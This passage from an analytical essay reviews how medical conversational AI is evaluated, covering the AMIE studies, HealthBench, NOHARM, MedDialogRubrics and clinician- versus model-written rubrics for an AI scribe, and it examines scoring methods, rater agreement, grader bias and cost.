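One experiment provides a rare check on the history-taking scores. Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose cases from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. These diagnoses were about as accurate as those AMIE made from its own consultations, and both sets were more accurate than the physicians' diagnoses. The researchers concluded that AMIE and the physicians were about equally good at gathering information, but that AMIE was better at interpreting it. Yet the specialists had given AMIE significantly higher marks than the physicians on all five PACES questions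 about history taking.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Both AMIE and the doctors usually had enough information for a good list of diagnoses within the first ten turns, so later questions may have improved the history without changing the diagnosis. Asking about allergies, for instance, matters for prescribing but rarely affects the diagnosis. But AMIE also wrote much longer and more structured replies, and Tu and colleagues accept that this may explain part of its advantage in empathy. I think it very likely affected the marks for history taking too.

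### How far the specialists agreed

The referee had also called the lack of information on reliability testing a major weakness. With three specialists per case, the researchers could now measure agreement, and the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a figure for each of the 32 questions. The measure is Randolph's kappa, which compares actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. With two possible answers it treats chance agreement as 50%, so if *p* is the proportion of pairs of specialists who agree,

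κ = 2*p* − 1

Kappa ranged from 0.51 (about 76% agreement) for taking a medication history to 0.91 (about 96% agreement) for explaining information comprehensively. It was above 0.6, the conventional threshold for "substantial" agreement, for 31 of the 32 questions.

However, the specialists only had to agree on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the physician. Suppose two specialists each answer yes in 90% of cases but pick those cases at random. They both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time, so they agree in 82% of cases and kappa is 0.64. That counts as "substantial" agreement, even though one specialist's answers are useless for predicting the other's. If they each say yes 95% of the time, kappa rises to 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect".

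The researchers chose this measure because "no" answers were rare, which makes other kinds of kappa hard to interpret. Their figures support the overall finding that AMIE usually did at least as well as the physicians. They are much weaker evidence that two specialists would give the same consultation the same mark, or would identify the same consultation as bad.

The researchers had tried to align the raters beforehand by writing instructions with sample ratings and revising them until clinicians in the US, India and the UK scored similarly. They also told the referee that their form was not a validated measurement instrument.

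### Return visits and pictures

In March 2025, Palepu and colleagues extended the method from diagnosis to treatment over time. Each of their 100 scenarios had three visits at least a day apart, and ten specialists scored the results. Every visit now had a reference plan, based on clinical guidelines, that set out which tests to do, which to order and how to treat the patient. *Nature* published a later version as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026).

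The researchers kept PACES and the GMC questionnaire but replaced the communication form with ten questions about management reasoning, such as how well the doctor monitored and adjusted the plan. Raters answered on a scale from poor to excellent. In a typical comparison on these questions, AMIE scored higher in 42% of cases and the physician in 8%. The remaining half were ties or had no usable rating.

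Narrower questions showed more clearly where the difference lay. At the first visit, specialists found AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for the physicians. They judged 89% of AMIE's treatment plans to be in line with the guidelines, against 75% of the physicians'. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the later visits, though not significantly. (The preprint also reports a highly significant difference in follow-up recommendations, of 100% against 98%. With 100 scenarios, a gap of two cases can't be significant, so one of those numbers must be wrong.)

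*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, May 2025) added images to the consultations. Across 105 scenarios, 25 actors could upload a photo of a rash, a heart tracing or a medical document if AMIE or the physician asked for one. Eighteen specialists scored the consultations, and nine new questions covered how AMIE or the physician handled the images. AMIE did better than the physicians on seven of these nine questions and on 29 of the 32 others.

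These new questions are worded generally because the same form has to work for a rash and a heart tracing. But a specialist has to know what a particular heart tracing shows to judge whether a doctor interpreted it correctly. The guideline questions in the study of return visits also require knowledge of the specific case. Both studies therefore moved further towards judging the content of the case, without writing separate criteria for each case.

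Google tested AMIE under physician oversight in July 2025. The scoring involved a reference management plan, first used in the study of return visits, and a question about escalation, which was already in the first AMIE study.

Escalation there meant moving the patient from text chat to a video call or an appointment in person. Specialists chose between four answers:

- The doctor failed to escalate when it was necessary, which could have caused harm.
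- The doctor escalated unnecessarily.
- The doctor escalated, and it was necessary.
- The doctor didn't escalate, and it wasn't necessary.

This is the closest the forms came to a direct question about danger. But the published comparison reduces the four answers to yes or no, so a missed emergency counts the same as a needless appointment. AMIE and the physicians could therefore have scored the same even if one had missed more emergencies and the other had sent more healthy people to a clinic.

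### The case for using one form

The most obvious advantage of a global form is that it is easy to reuse, and Google used the PACES questions in all three of these studies. A language model can also apply it. Tu and colleagues had AMIE score simulated conversations on four PACES questions, after showing it one example for each point on the scale. When AMIE's scores were used to compare its own conversations with the physicians', the resulting preferences matched the specialists' median verdict about as well as an individual specialist's did. The researchers then used AMIE's scores to check whether 1,142 practice conversations had improved after automated feedback. AMIE's training covered 5,230 medical conditions, too many for writing a checklist by hand for each to be practical.

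For a test with 100 or 150 scenarios, using global scores instead of case-specific checklists saves less work than it seems to. The scenario packs already contained the diagnosis, the ideal tests and the important points in the history, so clinicians had done much of the work of writing a checklist. They would still have had to agree on the wording and weight of each item and try the checklist out.

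Using the same form for every case also lets researchers combine results from very different patients. The AMIE studies depended less on this because the same specialists scored AMIE and the physician on the same case, so researchers could have averaged the differences between case-specific scores instead. And a 4 from a Canadian lung specialist may not mean the same thing as a 4 from an Indian neurologist.

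Comparing results across studies is even harder. AMIE's 30 out of 32 in one study and 29 out of 32 in another came from studies with different scenarios, physicians, specialists and underlying language models.

A better argument for OSCE-style scores is that doctors are familiar with the criteria. They know what it means to take a good history or show empathy, and they have some reason to trust criteria that their own profession uses. They could more easily have dismissed results from a form that Google had invented.

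The strongest argument for global scores is probably Palepu and colleagues' point about treatment. Two competent physicians with the same patient and the same information may choose different plans, depending on the circumstances. A rigid checklist would penalise one of them for a defensible decision, whereas a specialist asked whether the plan is appropriate can accept both. The argument applies much less to asking about red flags, where there is usually little room for reasonable disagreement.

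### What the chats could miss

Some of what the studies missed was due to the text chat rather than the form. Over text, a doctor can't hear that a patient is short of breath or see that they are pale. The physicians were also unused to consulting this way and had only two practice sessions, so their scores may understate how well they would do in a clinic.

The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who probably described their symptoms more clearly than most people would. When Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on computer-simulated patients with different personalities, its diagnoses were significantly less accurate for patients who spoke poor English, a weakness that no scoring form could have revealed from conversations with fluent actors.

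Blinding was imperfect too, because AMIE's style differed noticeably from the physicians'. Peter Szolovits, one of the referees, suggested that the actors should have been asked to guess whether they were talking to a human. Their guesses would have shown how well the blinding worked.

Other omissions do depend on the form. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* prints two consultations with the same fictional patient, Patricia Wilson, who is 45 and had chest pain two hours ago. The answer key gives the probable diagnosis as angina or a type of heart attack. The items in this table don't come from the study, but they illustrate what a case-specific rubric might include.

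| | Physician | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the pain and exertion | Asked | Didn't ask |
| Nausea or breathlessness | Asked | Didn't ask |
| Smoking and family history | Asked | Asked |
| Previous gallstones | Asked about medical conditions, but didn't find out | Found out |
| Advice | Go to an emergency room if the pain returns | Get assessed in person immediately |

The physician took a fuller history of the pain, while AMIE gave safer advice. Both listed a heart problem first, so both would have earned credit against the answer key. The escalation question could have picked up the difference in advice. But none of the 58 questions required checking whether the doctor had asked about exertion, one of the main clues to angina.

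The actor made this harder to judge. She told the physician almost at once that the pain had started while she was walking home from lunch, but she didn't volunteer this to AMIE, and the walk never came up in that chat.

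## 2025 to January 2026: criteria written for single conversations

A single checklist item, such as "asks whether exertion brings on the pain", would have caught what AMIE missed with Patricia Wilson. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test with 48,562 items of roughly this kind for 5,000 separate conversations. Earlier medical tests had used case-specific criteria on a much smaller scale. HealthBench's scoring was reused in later tests.

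The criteria come from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Language models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to expose a model's weaknesses produced others. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, who may be a patient or a clinician. The model is scored only on its reply, which should be "the best possible response to the user's last message", as OpenAI puts it in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

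### Points for and against

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe things a good reply should contain, and negative ones usually describe things it shouldn't. A grader marks each as met or not met, with no partial credit, and then

score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, works through an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The sample reply gets full marks. The last column adds an invented reply that ignores her fear of needles and makes up a clinical detail.

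| Criterion | Points | Sample reply | Invented worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the patient needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 8/22 = 0.36 |

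A reply that earned every positive point but made something up would score 14/22, or 0.64. Like weighted items in human exams, the penalty takes more points off for a dangerous statement but doesn't guarantee a fail. The AMIE reviewers also looked for false statements, but recorded them under one of 32 questions. In HealthBench, a made-up statement lowers the reply's single total score, which can fall below zero if the reply is bad enough.

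Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. Another 16% concern awareness of context, which includes asking for missing information. Only 8% concern the quality of communication, so a pleasant manner probably counts for much less than it does in a global OSCE-style score.

### Thirty-four shared criteria

HealthBench reuses 34 "consensus" criteria for situations that come up often, such as a possible emergency or a question that lacks important context. At least two physicians validated them, and they appear in 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. They combine features of the two kinds of rubric, because their wording is reusable, like that of a TelePACES question, but each criterion applies only where it is relevant.

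OpenAI also used the consensus criteria for its main check on HealthBench's LLM grader, GPT-4.1. Physicians judged whether particular replies met particular criteria, and OpenAI compared their answers with the grader's using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines precision (the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of truly met criteria that it found).

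The averaging matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", which average to a macro F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. When OpenAI compared physicians with each other in the same way, they scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

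That is a fairly low standard, though. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 physician judgments behind these figures. In 22.5% of cases, physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. Two people who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

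These judgments cover only the 34 shared criteria, so they don't show how well physicians would agree on HealthBench's tens of thousands of case-specific criteria. Agreement on those could be higher, because a criterion that names a particular drug leaves less to interpret, or lower, because fewer physicians vetted them.

### Why the physicians disagreed

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of the cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed about as often in cases with genuine medical uncertainty, where medicine itself has no clear answer (13.4%), as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%).

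Individual physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few harsh or lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 81.8% of the variation to the individual case and treat it as noise in the physicians' judgment. But that share also includes real differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians may agree, so not all of it is noise. The finding about missing context is the most useful one for anyone writing cases, but missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest is unexplained, and because no physician graded the same case twice, some of it could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

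### HealthBench scores and successors

OpenAI's own results, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, show how quickly scores rose (all figures are percentages):

| Model | All conversations | 1,000 hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The zero could be a negative average, since the scoring rounds negative averages up to zero. The stronger models are hardest to tell apart on the consensus criteria, which have the most physician backing.

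Physicians working without AI scored 13%. With help from the best models of April 2025, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. So many of the criteria reward completeness that a short, sensible answer loses points, much as the family physicians did on the psychiatry checklists of 1999. The scores therefore don't show that an unaided physician is a quarter as good as a chatbot.

HealthBench scores also depend on how the test is run. In December 2025, Inspect Evals repeated it on 250 conversations with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as the grader. o3 scored 50.5%, compared with about 60% in OpenAI's results, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.2%. The standard errors were around two points, so random sampling is unlikely to explain o3's lower score, and scores from different graders aren't safely comparable.

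OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including consultations, paperwork and research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. Long replies now lose points, as OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes, which makes it harder to gain points by mentioning everything.

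Physicians scored 43.7 on the new test, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version made for medical work, scored 59. By late May 2026, a system called MDIA had the top score on Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, with 62.7. OpenAI deliberately chose examples that were difficult for its own models, so GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians might have been larger on a random sample.

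### Whose standard of care?

Case-specific criteria can be wrong for a particular country. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, a chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health in India. Some answers that local clinicians would have judged safe and useful lost points for citing Indian laws or prices, because the criteria assumed American legal protections and costs in dollars. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenyan researchers have also criticised HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on expert opinion instead of stronger evidence.

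This problem affects global forms less, because an Indian reviewer judging whether a plan is sensible can apply Indian standards, whereas a fixed criterion reflects its author's assumptions wherever it is used. Researchers have responded by making local versions. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan with clinician review, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench.

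Another possible remedy is to tie each criterion to a published guideline. *GAPS* (2025) generates its criteria from guidelines automatically, arguing that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one point above another. But clinicians' criteria may already be close to the guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, used a language model to check the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional and found that guidelines supported 881 of them (89%) and contradicted only 28. The paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, so some of those 28 may be checking errors.

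### What a reply leaves out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test around how much harm an omission could do, which HealthBench doesn't measure. They took 100 cases from written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients. Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, 42 on average, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic.

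Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. The rating determines both what counts as an error and how serious it is:

| Rating | If the model recommends the action | If the model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Correct | Severe potential harm |
| 8 | Correct | Moderate |
| 7 | Correct | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain, no harm recorded | Uncertain, no harm recorded |
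| 3 | Mild | Correct |
| 2 | Moderate | Correct |
| 1 | Severe potential harm | Correct |

Harm can occur by omission (leaving out something necessary) or by commission (recommending something inappropriate). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The overall score combines precision, which falls when a model recommends harmful actions, with recall, which falls when it omits necessary ones. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has four necessary actions, and omitting one would be a severe error, omitting another a moderate error, and omitting either of the other two a mild error. The weights add up to 34, so a model that makes only the severe error has a recall of 10/34, or 0.29, while a model that makes only one mild error has a recall of 33/34, or 0.97.

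Wu and colleagues picked the weights from a range in which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95. The weights aren't an estimate that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs and close monitoring. Guidelines recommend stopping the drug after a reaction this severe, but a reviewer who didn't know that might rate Gemini's plan quite well on a global form because it sounds careful.

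### How often, and how certain

In the mid-2026 revision of the study, 20 prominent language models and four clinical AI tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools, which search medical references before answering, had the lowest rates of severe error.

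Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the variants. Making variants gets more use out of a case-specific rubric with little extra work, because the same list of actions works for all 11 versions.

The severe-error rates measure incomplete written advice, and nobody was harmed. The LLM grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might well have arranged anyway.

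For actions the specialists considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. But this rule counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that the specialists agreed about what to do than that they agreed about how dangerous it would be not to do it. The requirement for unanimity on severe errors partly compensates for this.

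Agreement was also high on the simpler question of whether a reply included a listed action. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians.

A separate test, *IatroBench* (2026), also found that a model can score much better on commission than on omission. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission, where 3 is the worst possible score, but 1.13 for omission. A rubric that only penalised harmful statements would have ranked it among the safest models.

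### One reply or a whole interview

In both HealthBench and NOHARM, the model writes a single reply to an existing text. This makes comparisons fair, because every model responds to the same words, but it leaves out much of what makes a consultation difficult.

Maria Lopez mentions her daily ibuprofen only if the doctor asks about medicines. In a single-reply test, her message could include the ibuprofen, so the model wouldn't need to ask, or it could leave it out, and a criterion could reward the model for asking. HealthBench has 594 conversations about seeking missing context. But the patient never answers, so the test can't show whether the model would have recognized that the ibuprofen mattered or changed its advice. In a full interview, one missed question can lead to a wrong diagnosis and then the wrong treatment.

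Interviews are also harder to score because each system has a different conversation, and a talkative patient can mention a fact before the doctor asks about it. Patricia Wilson told the physician about her walk but didn't tell AMIE. A rubric for interviews therefore has to specify whether the doctor gets credit for asking the question or for getting the answer.

Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make interviews repeatable by having a language model play the patient instead of an actor. Their test, *MedDialogRubrics*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria, about 12 per patient. Each criterion is a question a competent doctor should ask.

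To create a patient, the software starts from medical encyclopedias and guidelines, which supply a disease's typical symptoms, red flags, risk factors and similar-looking conditions. Language models then write an outline of the illness, the patient's background and the clinical details, including symptoms the patient doesn't have. Another model turns the record into an opening complaint. Automatic checks look for contradictions or missing symptoms, and cases that fail are revised or discarded.

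The simulated patient works from a list of separate facts, such as "headaches" or "two weeks". It answers only what the doctor asks, and if the record has no answer, it gives a plausible one that doesn't conflict with the rest. When a reply contradicts the record, the software blocks it and adds a correction that stays in place for the rest of the conversation. With ordinary instructions alone, the patient's hallucination rate was 0.129. Restricting it to the listed facts lowered the rate to 0.076, and the corrections lowered it further to 0.049. The patient could still occasionally invent a symptom and mislead the doctor.

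### Half the right questions

Gong and colleagues had four models from 2025 interview these patients. They instructed each model to take a full history and let it decide when to stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a match rate of about 52% after nine or ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40% and Qwen3 at 30% to 35%. GPT-5 started slowly, with less than 30% at turn four, but kept improving and had its best result in the longest interviews. (The interviews supposedly ended after 12 turns, yet the results include a category for 13 or more.)

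Gong and colleagues conclude that even the best model misses nearly half of the important questions, but their results may not support this. The conclusion is about coverage, the share of the listed questions that the model asked, whereas they describe the plotted measure as precision, the share of the model's questions that are on the list. If a model asked only two questions, both from a list of 12, its precision would be 100% but its coverage would be about 17%. However, their scoring formula measures weighted coverage, so the best model's 52% could be either.

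The ranking of the models is more believable than the exact percentages, but the choice of graders may have introduced bias. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 decided by majority vote whether an interview met each criterion. Two of these models also conducted interviews, and the third came from the same company as DeepSeek-R1. In a comparison with experts on 300 cases, the panel's F1 was between 75% and 79%.

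These criteria cover only the questions a model asks. A model could ask everything on the list and still recommend the wrong treatment, an error that NOHARM tests for.

### When a model writes the list

If a language model forgets that a doctor should ask about recent travel, it may leave travel off the list of criteria too. Every system that skips the question would then get full marks. This is a serious problem for a test meant to detect omissions, and Gong and colleagues built several safeguards into the way they produced the criteria:

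1. A language model proposes several sets of questions for a case, using a database of relationships drawn from medical guidelines.
2. A second model scores each set for relevance, completeness, clarity and similar qualities. A further check looks for red flags that the guidelines require and for unsafe or irrelevant questions.
3. Sets that score too low or fail the check go to another model for revision and then through the same tests again.
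4. Three experts vote to keep or delete each remaining question, and it needs at least two votes to survive. The researchers then merge duplicates and revise the wording in line with the experts' comments.

The guideline check is the best protection against a missing red flag, but it is limited by the quality of the database, and guidelines for a disease tend to describe its usual course. The human check is better at finding bad questions than missing ones. An expert given a list of 12 questions votes on those 12, and the comments are for clarifying or narrowing them. An expert could presumably comment that a question about travel is missing, but the voting procedure doesn't require anyone to look for gaps.

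NOHARM has a milder version of the same problem. Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician, with help from two models, merged these into 4,249 actions. Specialists had already independently reviewed the cases and their recommended management, and made minor changes to 61% of them, such as adding a test or a missing detail.

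Using eight models helps a great deal if they omit different things. If each had a 30% chance of omitting an action, independently of the others, all eight would omit it about once in 15,000 times. Real models are trained on much the same texts, so their omissions surely overlap more than independent ones would. Some evidence suggests that the overlap isn't complete. Wu and colleagues found that a model's advice improved more when models from a different company reviewed it than when the model reviewed its own work.

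An action that none of the eight models suggested wouldn't affect the score. A newer model would get no credit for suggesting something better and lose no points for giving a new kind of dangerous advice. The lists may therefore become less useful as models improve.

Human authors also leave gaps, as the Indian and Kenyan criticisms of HealthBench show, so a model's omissions should be compared with those of a tired physician who has a dozen criteria to write. One could measure both by having clinicians write their own lists for a sample of cases without seeing the model's, then counting the important questions that appear on only one list. Gong and colleagues did not make this count; they checked whether experts would keep what the models had written.

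## April 2026: the cost of a rubric for every case, and how far reviewers agree

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (April 2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues compared scores from rubrics that clinicians and a language model wrote separately for the same cases. They didn't count the items missing from each rubric. The study used 1,646 clinician-written rubrics for 823 cases, plus one model-written rubric per case. The rubrics scored notes by Hyperscribe, an AI scribe that listens to a human doctor's consultation and updates the patient's record. None of the cases involved a diagnostic chatbot. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work and employed or contracted four of the nine authors.

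Notes are easier to score than interviews. Nearly everything a good note should contain is in the transcript, so a reviewer only has to check whether the scribe recorded it. For an interview, the reviewer also has to know what the doctor should have asked. The study is therefore better evidence about the cost of writing rubrics than about how well they would work for diagnostic conversations.

### Best note, worst note

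The 823 cases came from primary care, psychiatry, oncology and behavioral health. Of these, 736 were segments of real consultations with 168 patients, and 87 were synthetic. Only 4.4% were high-acuity, so the study provides little evidence about emergencies.

Two clinicians worked on each case independently, from a pool of 20. Each followed the same steps:

1. Read the transcript and the patient's earlier records.
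2. Compare three to five notes that different versions of Hyperscribe wrote about the case, and pick the best and the worst.
3. Write weighted criteria, starting either from nothing or from a draft already filled in from the case materials.
4. Have a language model score the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passes only if the best note's lowest score is higher than the worst note's highest.

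The rubrics had a median of five criteria. These "case-specific" rubrics were partly global, because each had to include one criterion on completeness and one on whether the note repeated information already in the chart.

The scoring model gives each criterion a satisfaction score *s* between 0 and 1. With *w* for the criterion's weight,

score = 100 × Σ*ws* ÷ Σ*w*

This invented example concerns a patient whose doctor raises the dose of a blood pressure drug:

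| Criterion | Weight | Best note | Worst note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the new dose | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Records the patient's new cough | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Covers everything important in the transcript | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't repeat what the chart already contains | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 11.5/14 = 82% | 6/14 = 43% |

If the best note scored 82, 79 and 82 over three runs and the worst scored 43, 43 and 50, the rubric would pass, because the best note's lowest score (79) is higher than the worst note's highest (50). The rubric would fail if the worst note scored 80 in even one run.

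### What the acceptance test selects

The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 or 3,108 passed (the paper gives both figures). The researchers then used two per case. On these rubrics, the best note scored a median of 82.9 points higher than the worst on a 100-point scale, so on half of them the worst note scored about 17 or less.

Shah, Hines and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the rubrics capture their writers' judgement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The test had already discarded every rubric on which the best note didn't win, so only the size of the gap is informative. The rubric writers also knew which note was supposed to win when they wrote the criteria.

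The three scoring runs add little protection, because the scoring model was so consistent. When it rescored a note on a clinician's rubric, the median change in score was zero. A rubric unrelated to note quality would therefore score the right note higher almost half the time by chance, and a clinician who wrote three such rubrics would have nearly a 90% chance of at least one passing. Real clinicians surely did much better than chance, but a fairer test would have used notes they hadn't seen.

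The test can also reject sensible rubrics, because a fair rubric should give similar scores to two notes of similar quality, and doing so fails the test. One reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring rules, according to the team's companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026).

### Seven versions of the scribe

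The researchers next applied the rubrics to seven versions of Hyperscribe. Each version wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. For every case, they used each rubric to rank the ten notes and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

| Version | Median score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
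| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| More structured data | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The rubrics detected a real change when newer language models raised the median score by about 11 points, after three rounds of engineering had barely moved it.

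In the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other clearly better than either did with the model's. The study's main result is that in the last three versions, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other.

The differences are small in practical terms. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means two rubrics put about 35 of the 45 pairs of notes in the same order, and a tau of 0.38 means about 31. The model's biggest advantage, 0.45 against 0.38, is a difference of between one and two pairs.

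### Ceiling compression

Clinicians' rubrics agreed less as the notes improved, from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43. The clinicians hadn't become less consistent, since their rubrics stayed the same throughout. Shah, Hines and colleagues blame *ceiling compression*: when most notes score close to the maximum, small disagreements are enough to reorder them. In this invented example, the second rubric differs from the first by the same amounts each time:

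| | Early version, rubric 1 | Early version, rubric 2 | Late version, rubric 1 | Late version, rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 86 | 98 | 94 |
| Note B | 70 | 73 | 95 | 98 |
| Note C | 50 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Tau | | 1.00 | | 0.33 |

In each of the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. But some notes were still poor, and the standard deviation fell only from about 33 points to 28.

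Ceiling compression should also have reduced the model's agreement with the clinicians, but that agreement rose slightly. Shah, Hines and colleagues conclude that the model-written rubrics also got better at ranking notes. The rubrics themselves couldn't have improved, because OpenAI's o3 wrote the 823 rubrics once and the researchers applied the same ones to all seven versions. Only the notes changed. Perhaps the later notes differed mostly in completeness and repetition, which every rubric had to cover, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

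There is also a statistical reason why a model can agree with clinicians better than they agree with each other. Suppose each rubric's scores combine a judgement that all reviewers share with quirks of its own. If a clinician's scores correlate with the shared part at *a* and the model's at *b*, and the quirks are unrelated, then

clinician–clinician correlation = *a*², clinician–model correlation = *ab*

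With *a* at 0.70 and *b* at 0.75, the correlations are 0.49 and 0.53. Tau behaves similarly, though the formula isn't exact for it. The model has the higher correlation only because it is closer to the average opinion. That is good for many purposes, but one clinician's "quirk" may be a criterion about a drug interaction that the other clinician and the model both omitted.

### The same ranking for different reasons

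Shah, Hines and colleagues themselves warn that two rubrics can rank notes identically while rewarding different things. Suppose the worst note in a set repeats old information and omits a penicillin allergy. It would rank last on a rubric about repetition and on one about allergies. If engineers then fix the repetition, the score on the first rubric goes up even though the allergy is still missing.

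In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem directly on 105 HealthBench questions. They had a language model edit its replies as lightly as possible to satisfy every criterion in a model-written rubric, then checked whether the edited replies also did better on the physicians' rubric. They also ran the test in the opposite direction, and with replies edited to fail every criterion.

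The measure is the net number of criteria on the second rubric that changed, divided by the number that could have changed. If a reply fails four of the physicians' criteria, and editing fixes two but makes the reply fail one it had met, the result is (2 − 1)/4, or 25%.

Satisfying the rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, produced no improvement on the physicians' rubrics. Satisfying those written by Anthropic's Opus-5 produced a small but statistically significant improvement. But replies edited to fail one rubric usually did substantially worse on the other. All the model-written rubrics had middling results on the usual measures, such as similarity of wording or correlation between scores, which did not reveal this asymmetry.

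Part of the asymmetry is unsurprising, since a reply that fails every criterion on one list is probably bad by any standard. Still, the result suggests that a cheap model-written rubric is more useful for detecting when a new version gets worse than as a target for improving it. It doesn't prove that the physicians' rubrics were better, because satisfying those also did little to raise scores on the model-written rubrics.

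### $29.50 or two cents

Clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics over five months, including training. Shah, Hines and colleagues divide this by the 3,108 accepted rubrics, which gives 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The model's 823 rubrics cost about $14, or $0.02 each.

The clinicians' time and cost per rubric depend on which rubrics are counted. If only the 1,646 that ended up in the benchmark are counted, each took 34 minutes and cost $56. Each case had two rubrics, which together took 67 minutes and cost $112.

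The two prices also aren't directly comparable, because a clinician's rubric had passed the acceptance test and the model's rubrics had not been put through it. To test a model's rubric the same way, someone would have to read the case and choose the best and worst notes, which must account for a good part of the 17.7 minutes.

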